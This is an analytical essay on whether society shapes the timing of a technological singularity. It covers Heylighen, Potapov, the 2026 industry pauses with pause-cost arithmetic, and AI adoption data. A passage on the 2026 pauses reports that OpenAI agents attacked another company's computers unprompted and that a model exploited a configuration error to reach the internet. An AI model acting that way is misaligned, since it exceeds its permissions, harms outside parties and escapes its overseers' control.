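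Heylighen compares the social effect of cheap transport and communication to that of a smooth table on billiard balls. On a rough table, the first ball stops before it reaches the second, while on a smooth one a single shot can set a dozen moving. Likewise, one person's actions can affect strangers on the other side of the world. People then get in each other's way more often, which he calls social friction.

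### Coordination through shared traces

Institutions reduce social friction, much as traffic rules let drivers share a crossing. Heylighen thinks many institutions develop without a plan through stigmergy, a process that biologists first described in termites. In stigmergy, individuals are coordinated by the traces they leave in their shared surroundings. For example, an animal crossing a field flattens the grass, others follow because the walking is easier, and in time their feet make a path. None of them intends to help the others or needs to know that they exist.

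Some of the traces people leave help others choose between existing things. Links to a web page, for example, help Google judge how important the page is. Other traces let people make something new, as when Wikipedia editors improve each other's text without meeting. Innovation speeds up because anyone can build on what others have left, and some innovations improve the shared medium itself.

In 2007 Heylighen thought the Internet had removed most of the physical obstacles to sharing knowledge but few of the social ones. A discovery published online could improve lives around the world within days, but it was more likely to get lost among less relevant pages. He thought the institutions needed to prevent this were missing. He expected the web to learn from its users by strengthening well-used links, as a brain strengthens well-used connections, until people and computers together formed a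 "global brain".

He was right about some of what such a system would do. For example, he described a software agent that could find suitable researchers to invite to a workshop, and AI systems can now handle requests like that. But he expected the agents to rely on links and formal categories that people had built into the web. Instead, a few companies trained large language models on text that millions of people had put online, including Wikipedia. This outcome fits his account of how people accumulate knowledge much better than his expectation that the network itself would become intelligent.

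### From population to human capability

To show how society and technology speed each other up, Heylighen uses a model by Korotayev and his colleagues:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N and dT/dt = cNT.

N is population, T is technology, bT is the largest population that technology can support, and a, b and c are constants. If population stays close to bT, it follows von Foerster's hyperbola, as in Kremer's model.

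World population stopped following that curve in the 1960s, but Heylighen argues that the feedback may have continued in another form. Smaller families invested more in each child. Healthier and better-educated people invent more, and their inventions improve health and education in turn. Growth then shifts from the number of people to their abilities.

Whether this still leads to a singularity depends on how quickly people's abilities grow. Suppose population is constant and *h* is the inventiveness of an average person, so that

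dT/dt = cNhT.

If *h* rises in proportion to T, the right-hand side is proportional to T², and technology still reaches infinity at a finite date. If *h* levels off, growth becomes exponential. Heylighen gives good reasons for *h* to rise, but none for it to keep rising in proportion to technology. Years of schooling and healthy life can't double indefinitely. AI could raise *h* much further, but the feedback would then depend mainly on machines. That would make the case for a social singularity more like the case for an intelligence explosion.

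He accepts that human potential is hard to measure and suggests measuring productivity instead. One measure of productivity is output per person in the United States, and its long, steady growth is hard to reconcile with hyperbolic growth.

Heylighen sums up the forecasts by Vinge, von Foerster, Kurzweil, and Johansen and Sornette as about 2040, give or take a decade or two, and doesn't calculate a date himself. Two of these forecasts come from technological trends and two from social ones. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may look, because von Foerster's curve stopped working after 1962, as Heylighen explains, and so can't support the other forecasts. He is much less confident in the date than in the kind of change he expects.

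Others who look at very long periods disagree about the date. Grinin and his co-authors divide the history of technology since 40,000 BCE into phases, in which breakthroughs accumulate and people then improve and spread them. They calculate that the singularity will occur in the early twenty-second century.

Bellina and colleagues say the idea that a blow-up date marks a transition to something new is closer to philosophical speculation, because it often assumes without direct evidence that growth will continue at its current rate. Heylighen offers stigmergy and competition as mechanisms, in addition to a curve, but these could just as easily produce steady improvement, so they don't show that a sudden transition is coming.

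### Potapov's next level of control

Heylighen calls the emergence of the global brain a metasystem transition, a term from the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin. In *Technological Singularity*, Alexey Potapov (2018) bases his definition of the singularity on this idea. His essay also appears in *AI and the Singularity*, edited by Logan and Braga (2020), which collects arguments for and against the singularity.

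A metasystem transition happens when a new control system forms above existing ones and selects among their possible states. For example, an animal with simple reflexes always reacts to the same signal in the same way, while an animal that can learn has another level of control that links signals to different reactions. In Turchin's sequence, thought controls these learned associations, and culture controls thought.

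Potapov adds a timeline with two rules:

- Systems at a given level of control grow exponentially in capacity or complexity, at least until the next transition.
- Each interval between transitions is shorter than the last by a roughly constant factor, and growth speeds up by a roughly constant factor after each transition.

Intervals that shrink like this add up to a finite time, as the doubling times in hyperbolic growth do. Potapov defines the singularity as the point where these patterns end. His evidence comes largely from Kurzweil's comparison of 15 lists of key events, so hindsight could explain the second rule as easily as it could explain the milestone curves.

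He expects the next transition to produce a system whose complexity doubles in less than six months and exceeds that of all existing control systems within a few decades. At that rate, complexity would grow at least a million-fold in ten years.

Potapov's prediction is hard to check because he doesn't settle on a measure of complexity. The computing used to train the largest AI models had been doubling about every five to six months since 2010, so it was already growing at about this rate when he wrote. METR's time horizon has also recently doubled in less than half a year. But he uses the number of transistors in computers as an example of growing complexity, and the number in a processor has doubled only about every two years. Depending on the measure, the transition could have been under way before 2018 or might not have started yet.

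Potapov says the event may be "neither purely technological, nor truly singular". It may not be purely technological because the next level would probably control culture, which has so far depended on human brains with help from books and computers. People connected through the Internet might form that level, or computers might steer culture through their recommendations. He also thinks people might have no part in it. The event would not be truly singular because nothing physical can grow to infinity. He thinks an S-curve is more realistic, but if growth doesn't start to slow for several more decades, it could look like a singularity to the people living through it.

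### A social theory can still be deterministic

Potapov lists "We Have Choice" among the misconceptions about the singularity. He describes the laws of metasystem transitions as flexible but objective, so evolution continues whatever people want. He finds it hard to imagine every country banning all the technologies that might lead to the next transition, because countries and companies have their own interests.

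That last point is about politics, and Vinge had made a similar argument about rival governments. It may well be true, but it doesn't follow from a law of evolution. If governments could agree on a ban and enforce it, nothing in Turchin's sequence would cause the machines to be built anyway.

Potapov also accepts that governments, companies and scientific societies can speed up or slow down a technology by funding or restricting it. This matters a great deal for forecasting, because changing the speed changes the date. But he thinks they can't change which technologies develop fastest. For example, he expects artificial general intelligence to arrive before anyone can copy a human brain into a computer, whichever people prefer, because copying a brain would need far more computing power.

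Heylighen leaves almost as little to deliberate choice. In his account, competition favours useful institutions even if nobody designs them. This may explain why good institutions survive, but not why they would appear in time to deal with a new technology. He doesn't estimate how long the Internet would take to develop the institutions it lacked.

Technological determinism is the idea that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt. Those who study the social shaping of technology argue instead that interests, institutions and decisions affect what people build and what happens to it. MacKenzie's work on supercomputers belongs to this second tradition. It describes how designers set their targets by what they expected of each other. Heylighen and Potapov don't fit neatly into either tradition, because they think society and technology change each other but nobody is really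 in control of the result.

### Rival views of technological history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they disagree about history. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". The two groups differ on whether intelligence can exist outside living things, how far ahead it makes sense to forecast, and what path technology follows in the long run. Knowing how today's AI systems work doesn't settle any of these questions, so Fisher and Severini want historians and others to count as experts too.

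They also separate people who think the transformation is inevitable from those who think it is likely. Kurzweil, who has called the singularity humanity's destiny, is in the first group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is in the second, because his forecast depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible.

Fisher and Severini find the same confidence in Vinge's early work. In 1983 he was more certain that a singularity would come than of how it would happen. Ten years later his argument also relied on people's desire to get ahead of their competitors. Anyone who believes the first superintelligent machine will give its owner a decisive advantage has a strong reason to build it before others do. A forecast can therefore help bring about the event it predicts, much as shared roadmaps helped sustain Moore's law.

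This explains well why people can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, but new data can still narrow the disagreement. METR's time horizon has grown many times over since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025. Sceptics who thought AI would never complete long technical tasks would have to reconsider, but those who doubted that this ability would transform society could keep that view, because METR doesn't measure social change.

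### An explosion inside a few laboratories

Someone could accept everything Heylighen says about the past and still expect an intelligence explosion that involves very few people. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the usual version, in which AI systems improve their own design. To run this process, a company would need computers, electricity and money, but not millions of customers, new schools or better institutions.

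According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), accounts of the singularity combine acceleration, superintelligence and a break in human history, but the break could take from a few hours to several decades. Over decades, governments could pass laws and investors could change their minds many times. If it took only a few hours, hardly anyone outside the company developing the technology would know what was happening.

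There is some evidence that progress in laboratories can speed up without a similar change outside them. METR found that AI had probably sped up progress at Anthropic, while most executives in a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect at their own firms. Developers can use AI in their own research before the rest of the economy benefits from it.

But none of this amounts to an explosion yet. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* More than a year later, OpenAI still described people as central to its research.

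Laboratories also depend on the rest of society for their equipment. Much of the growth in training computation has come from larger budgets, paid for by investors and customers who expect a return. An intelligence explosion will need new chips, power stations and a great deal of investment if AI progress continues to require more computing, but it could continue on the computers a company already owns if better algorithms are enough. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is too uncertain to show which is true. So the laboratory argument is a serious objection to the view that a singularity must involve the whole of society, but it depends on software improving very quickly without more hardware.

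### Date, form and consequences

People who say that society would shape a singularity may mean that society would affect its date, its form or its consequences. The claim about the date is the easiest to defend. Even Potapov, who thinks the overall direction is fixed, accepts that funding and restrictions change the speed. In the laboratory scenario, too, investors have to pay for the computers before the process can begin.

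Heylighen expected the intelligence that emerged to be a network that included everyone, whereas the most capable AI systems now belong to a few companies. This difference has social as well as technical causes, since training a leading model costs more than almost any university or group of volunteers could afford. Such systems may not remain limited to a few companies, because other developers could later produce them more cheaply.

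The claim about consequences doesn't require society to influence the date. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo imagines a superintelligence that emerges in an economy whose policies put competition and growth above other aims. He argues that these policies would make it more likely to harm people and the environment, and that even business leaders would be at risk once machines did their jobs better. This thought experiment can't establish how likely the harm is, but it gives a reason to expect the same machine to behave differently under different economic rules.

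Journalism is a small example of how this might work. In an essay in Logan and Braga's collection, the media researcher Andrey Miroshnichenko describes how the Associated Press began using software to write reports on company earnings. Its journalists had written 300 of these reports a quarter, and the software wrote 4,400. He argues that the quality of the writing mattered little, because publishers needed more articles at a lower cost. He concludes that nothing can stop software from taking over newsrooms unless a society decides to keep people in these jobs because they need work, even if machines could do it more efficiently.

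## The pauses and limits of 2026: whether decisions and supply move the date

Events in 2026 offer a small test of whether people can delay a singularity by deciding to go slower. OpenAI twice stopped part of its most advanced training, and Anthropic put off training its next model. Both companies acted for safety reasons, while competitors, investors and the US president were pushing them to go faster.

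### What the companies did

Employees of the companies that develop the most advanced AI were among the first to ask for a way to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, rather than asking their employers to slow down, because every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it.

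That same month, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's computers during a test, though nobody had asked them to. In August, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic also halted some of its work that summer.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models, but AI was also helping to build its successors, and he feared that progress would outrun safety work. He thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability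 could greatly reduce the risk. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Eight days later, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models because one of them had used a configuration error to reach the internet. It had teams of AI agents look for other ways out and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also shelved its planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

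Anthropic's delay is the longest so far. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and more control over its behavior. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

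### The pressure to keep going

Most incentives still favoured speed. Much of the industry's progress has come from companies competing to build more powerful models (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The White House encouraged these companies because it wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

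Investors also had a financial interest in fast development. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market debut in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Amodei's call for a slower pace "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi reports. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the delay. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

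On 29 September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. A company could have both and still develop AI at full speed. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

In his second essay, Amodei therefore asks Congress to make safety measures mandatory. Under his plan, the government could block the training or release of a dangerous model, and companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

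If Sacks is right about the costs, then audits and risk assessments would mainly slow smaller companies. That would do little to delay a singularity, because those companies don't determine how fast AI advances. A compulsory waiting period would also slow large companies, which can't pay to avoid it.

### How much progress a pause costs

Suppose that AI's time horizon *h* doubles every D months, and that a pause of length *d* stops all progress. After the pause,

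h(t) = h₀ × 2^((t − d)/D).

AI misses *d*/*D* doublings during the pause and reaches every later level exactly *d* later than it otherwise would. The table uses the recent doubling time of about four months and the two months that Anthropic's latest data might imply.

| Pause | Doublings lost if D is four months | Doublings lost if D is two months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in September (11 days) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
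| OpenAI in August (two weeks) | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Anthropic from November (six weeks) | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| One extra year | 3 | 6 |
| Two extra years | 6 | 12 |

If the time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week pause sets it back by about a ninth of a doubling, leaving it 8% shorter than it would have been. A six-week pause leaves it 21% shorter. A one-year delay would leave it at an eighth of its expected length, and a two-year delay at a sixty-fourth.

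Amodei is not asking for a complete stop, so his extra time would have to come from slower progress. On the four-month trend, AI reaches a time horizon of one working year in September 2028, which is 21 months from December 2026. To arrive a year later, progress would have to run at

21/33 ≈ 64%

of its usual speed, and to arrive two years later, at 21/45 ≈ 47%. He doesn't define "critical levels of capability" as a time horizon, so this date is only an example.

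The proposed waiting period could provide much of that time. Suppose that each new generation of models takes four months to develop and doubles the time horizon. About five generations would fit before September 2028, and adding 60 to 90 days to each would delay the date by 10 to 15 months. This estimate is probably too high, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

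### Why the real delay may be shorter or longer

No actual pause stopped all progress. OpenAI's September pause applied only to its most capable models. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. A company can also keep installing chips and planning experiments during a pause, then train faster when it resumes.

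A pause may also come at a time that suits the company. A reader of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose such a public deception. Nobody outside the company can check this yet.

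Withholding a finished model may delay progress even less. In November, OpenAI published a chart of its progress that included GPT-6.2 and a better internal model, so its researchers had already moved beyond the model it shelved.

Other changes could lengthen the delay. The employees whom Anthropic moved to safety projects may not return to their old work in January. Mathur reports that the company now trains its most sensitive models on highly restricted computers and assesses whether a major new algorithm is safe before using it in training. Both precautions could slow research long after the pause ends. Amodei also said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

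### Money, chips and electricity

Limits on supply could move the date much further than these pauses did. Training computation has grown about 4.5-fold a year, with about 1.7-fold coming from cheaper computing and the rest from larger budgets. Suppose that algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed. Together, these improvements amount to

log₂ 4.5 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.2 + 1.6 = 3.8

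doublings a year. If budgets stopped growing, the total would fall to

log₂ 1.7 + log₂ 3 ≈ 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4,

or 63% of the usual rate. The next table shows what this would do to the September 2028 date if the time horizon slowed in proportion.

| What stops growing | Speed of progress | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 63% | About 12 months |
| All computing power for training | 42% | About 29 months |

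So flat budgets alone would provide about as much extra time as the lower end of Amodei's request, even if no one decided to slow down for safety. The estimate is rough and probably too low, because it assumes algorithms would improve just as fast if computing power grew more slowly.

The second row describes a physical shortage. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, and manufacturers take years to build new memory plants. Data centres also need electricity, which requires money and permission from utilities and regulators to connect to the grid. A local measure, such as Texas's pause on data-centre connections, delays AI only if developers can't find power elsewhere soon enough.

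Anthropic was not short of money after its stock-market listing. It can spend that money on safety, but also on computing power that would speed up later progress.

### Did progress slow down in 2026?

The available measurements show no slowdown. METR found that Anthropic's capability index had risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. OpenAI's chart also shows a "steep acceleration in 2026", as Pachocki writes in a post for OpenAI. He bases this on log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining:

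L = average of −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%.

Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to AI doing the research. If he is right, earlier social decisions to spend money sped up progress in 2026 much more than the later ones to pause slowed it.

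The measurements can't show that the pauses had no effect, however, because they are far too imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. At one doubling every four months, the upper end is

log₂(729/320) × 4 ≈ 4.8 months

ahead of the central estimate, and the lower end is 3.6 months behind it. An 11-day pause would be invisible in such data, and so would a six-week one. Anthropic's delay has not even ended yet, so it can't have affected any model that METR has measured.

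Progress might also have been faster without the pauses. The evidence from 2026 therefore rules out a large slowdown, but not a delay of a few weeks. A one-year delay would be easy to see, because the time horizon would be only an eighth of what the trend predicts.

### How a coordinated slowdown would differ

When one company pauses, its competitors limit how much it can delay AI as a whole. Suppose that the leading company pauses for a time *d*, and that the next company is *g* behind and keeps going. The most advanced AI then arrives later by

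min(d, g),

the shorter of the two. If the leader pauses for six weeks and its rival is four weeks behind, the delay is four weeks and the leader loses first place. If a company that isn't leading pauses, there is no delay at all.

Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. So one company acting alone could delay the most advanced AI by a few months at most, however long it paused. All the American companies together could delay it by six to 12 months if Chinese developers continued at full speed. That is usually less than the "extra year or two", which may be why Amodei's plan also includes talks with China and restrictions on selling it advanced chips.

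This calculation may underestimate what American companies could achieve. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, including by training on those models' answers, so a slowdown in the United States could slow them too. They may also find it easier to keep up with American companies than to overtake them.

Another reader of StanislavKrym's post gave an example of why a company might want everyone to slow down but refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think things have an 80% chance of going well if they develop advanced AI quickly themselves, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. By their own estimate, stopping alone would then lower the odds of a good outcome, even if they thought a slower pace for everyone would be best. The argument depends on the company's confidence that it is safer than its competitors, and every company could believe that about itself.

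OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes the same case for common rules. The company describes its September pause as having "a real competitive cost" and says it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. It proposes limits on how far AI can advance before developers show that they have adequate safeguards. Pachocki suggests defining those limits by log-perplexity. He expects powerful new abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70 and wants developers to agree on a first limit that they won't cross until they can monitor AI better.

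Companies can compare their scores only if they use the same test. Microsoft has already run OpenAI's test on one of its models and reported a score of 0.819, close to the score of the model OpenAI used to build GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test covers only pretraining. A limit based on it alone would have barely slowed progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came mostly from later stages of training, so an effective agreement would have to cover those stages too.

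Companies would also need a way to check on each other. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither has so far given them all the access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without revealing much.

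Supporters of a slowdown disagree about how far it should go. Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian governments might build advanced AI first. But thezvi points out that this objection wouldn't apply to a pause that included everyone, and asks whether Amodei would support one.

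## Adoption of AI: how fast new capability changes society

Pauses and shortages affect how soon companies can build more capable AI. But if a singularity means that human life changes beyond recognition, people also have to put that AI to use, which could take much longer than building it. The best-known case for a long delay is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities keep improving quickly.

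Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will have many chances to influence what AI does, as they had with earlier inventions. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal technologies.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the product's wider spread through society, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives a code editor with built-in AI as an example of a product, and people using AI to create simple apps as an example of early adoption.

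Each stage has its own maximum speed. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this process took over two decades, because a company can't safely put thousands of cars on the road to find out what they do wrong. Many organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, which an AI system can't learn by reading.

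Mistakes slow adoption too. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and a warning based on that comes too late to help the doctor.

If these limits hold, faster AI research makes little difference to when society changes. Suppose a technology takes five years to develop and another 20 to spread. Making the research five times as fast would cut the total only from 25 years to 21.

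### How factories switched to electricity

The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, compared computers with the electric dynamo to explain why a major invention can take so long to raise productivity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Yet by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

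In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the first factories to use electricity mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Connecticut in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The machines still had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

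Later, factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and repair one section without stopping the others. The table combines Devine's figures with electricity shares from the BBC and from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Yearly growth since previous row |
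|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% | 127 | n/a |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 1.4% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 1.2% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 322 | 5.6% |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors grew from a small share of factory power to more than half, but output per hour grew no faster than before. Its growth surged in the 1920s, nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station.

The main reason for the delay was that old factories still worked, so replacing them was rarely profitable. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional power companies took over from small local ones. David and Wright also point to changes in the labor market that had little to do with electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Firms became choosier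 about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause but doesn't show how much of the speedup came from electricity.

The spread of electric motors in factories is good evidence that the number of users can rise for decades before productivity does. But it is a poor guide to how long AI will take to raise productivity, because factory owners had to wait until it was worth replacing their buildings, whereas an office can change its software without rebuilding. Reorganising the work may still be slow, but we can't infer from the history of electric motors whether it will take five years or 30.

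### How many firms use AI

The best regular figures on AI use by American firms come from a U.S. Census Bureau survey. It represents all employers except farms and produces new data every two weeks, according to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). Until autumn 2025, the survey asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. By that definition, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation.

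In November the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounting. The share was 17.3% under the new wording. The change in wording probably caused most of the jump between the two series, which makes adoption appear to have nearly doubled in two months.

By early May 2026, the share had reached 19.8%. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts it at about 40% for information businesses and 14% for shops. Larger firms also use AI more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it. Because large firms employ so many people, the 18% of firms using AI last winter accounted for 32% of employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The 32% includes everyone employed at those firms, whether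 or not they used AI themselves.

Firms have so far predicted their own AI adoption well. At the start of 2025, about 9% said they planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use by the end of June was in line with this. Just over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, which is close to the May figure.

For a rough longer forecast, suppose that the share p follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. Then

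ln[p/(1 − p)]

rises in a straight line. The old question gives a line that reaches 50% of firms in early 2030, and the new one gives mid-2030. Six months of survey data are a weak basis for the second date, and the true ceiling could be lower. But if the forecast is right, AI will go from under 5% of firms to half in about six years. Electric motors took about 20 years to make the same gain in their share of factory power.

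That comparison overstates AI adoption, because a firm counts as a user if it uses AI for anything at all, whereas the share of factory power measured how much work the motors did.

### How much work people do with it

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about individuals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all work hours. The resulting gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875%, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it:

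labour saved = share of hours × time saved per hour.

For the upper estimate, this is 3.5% × 25% ≈ 0.9%. Both factors have probably risen since 2024, but neither is enough for a singularity on its own. If people used AI for only 3.5% of their work, it would save only 3.5% of labour even if it did that work instantly. If everyone used the 2024 systems all day with the same benefit, the saving would be large but still only 25% of labour.

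ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its release, which people often cite as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the early users were mostly curious people trying a free product. A year later ChatGPT apparently had about 200 million users, but it would have had about 700 million if it had kept adding people at its initial rate.

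They also report that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out. Use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. This example partly works against their argument. The low figure shows how slowly people change their habits, but OpenAI increased use by changing the product instead. Developers can't change a hospital's rules on who may prescribe drugs in the same way.

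There is less evidence on output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which most executives had seen no effect of AI at their firms. This fits the view that AI changes society slowly, but it would also fit the early years of a faster transition, since productivity barely responded to electricity until factories reorganised.

### Could AI carry out its own adoption?

One reply from people who expect rapid change is that only AI developers need to adopt AI for an intelligence explosion to happen, and that they have the strongest motive to reorganise their work around AI. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, which takes this view, with an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect progress to depend on repeated contact with the outside world.

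The other reply is that very capable AI would remove many of the barriers itself. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI system that learned as well as a person could join a firm like a new employee, ask colleagues about whatever nobody had written down, and then reorganise the work. Firms wouldn't need to develop new products or train their staff first.

This argument is strong for work that people do on computers, but weaker where the delay comes from somewhere else. A drug trial has to last long enough for patients to get better or worse, however clever its designer is. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the delay in modernising it is very expensive. They think AI can't overcome limits like these by improving its own design, although they admit that their whole thesis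 is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

They write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument, because it concerns how AI spreads and not how capable it is. That is consistent, but it means that METR's time horizons, which measure capability, can't test the argument. Testing it requires evidence about how AI is used, some of which takes decades to collect.

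A little evidence suggests that technology is easier to forecast than its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote the essay "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo accepted this criticism in a discussion with one of them. One forecaster's record proves little, but Kurzweil's predictions were also better about devices than about their use.

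### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025 both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that everything changes with "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, including learning and working together, but faster and more cheaply.

Until then, they all expect AI to behave much like a normal technology. When it automates one task, people move to another, and industries hand over work gradually as they learn to trust it. Automating part of AI research would speed up the whole, but not dramatically, because the remaining parts would limit the overall pace. METR later found that AI had multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. This early test of the prediction falls close to the line between a modest and a dramatic effect.

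They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next ten years, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would then have failed. But they don't think anyone can build such a system in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from real use, which takes time. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think AI companies will more likely than not build one within a decade by automating their own research.

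Both sides thought that AI might outscore experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science on its own.

Part of this agreement may not have lasted. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, but this doesn't clearly contradict the prediction about science, because mathematicians don't need to run experiments. In the statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030. A year later, he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

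### When adoption decides the date

Adoption matters most if the singularity is defined as a period of accelerating change across society. A laboratory could have an extraordinary machine for years while schools, hospitals and most firms changed little. Kurzweil's 2024 definition depends on adoption even more directly, since people can merge with computers only if regulators allow the necessary devices and users accept them.

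Explosive economic growth is a less clear case. It would require AI to do a large share of production, but not every firm would have to adopt it. A few highly automated companies could grow very quickly and take customers from the rest, if they could get enough energy and materials, and permission to build.

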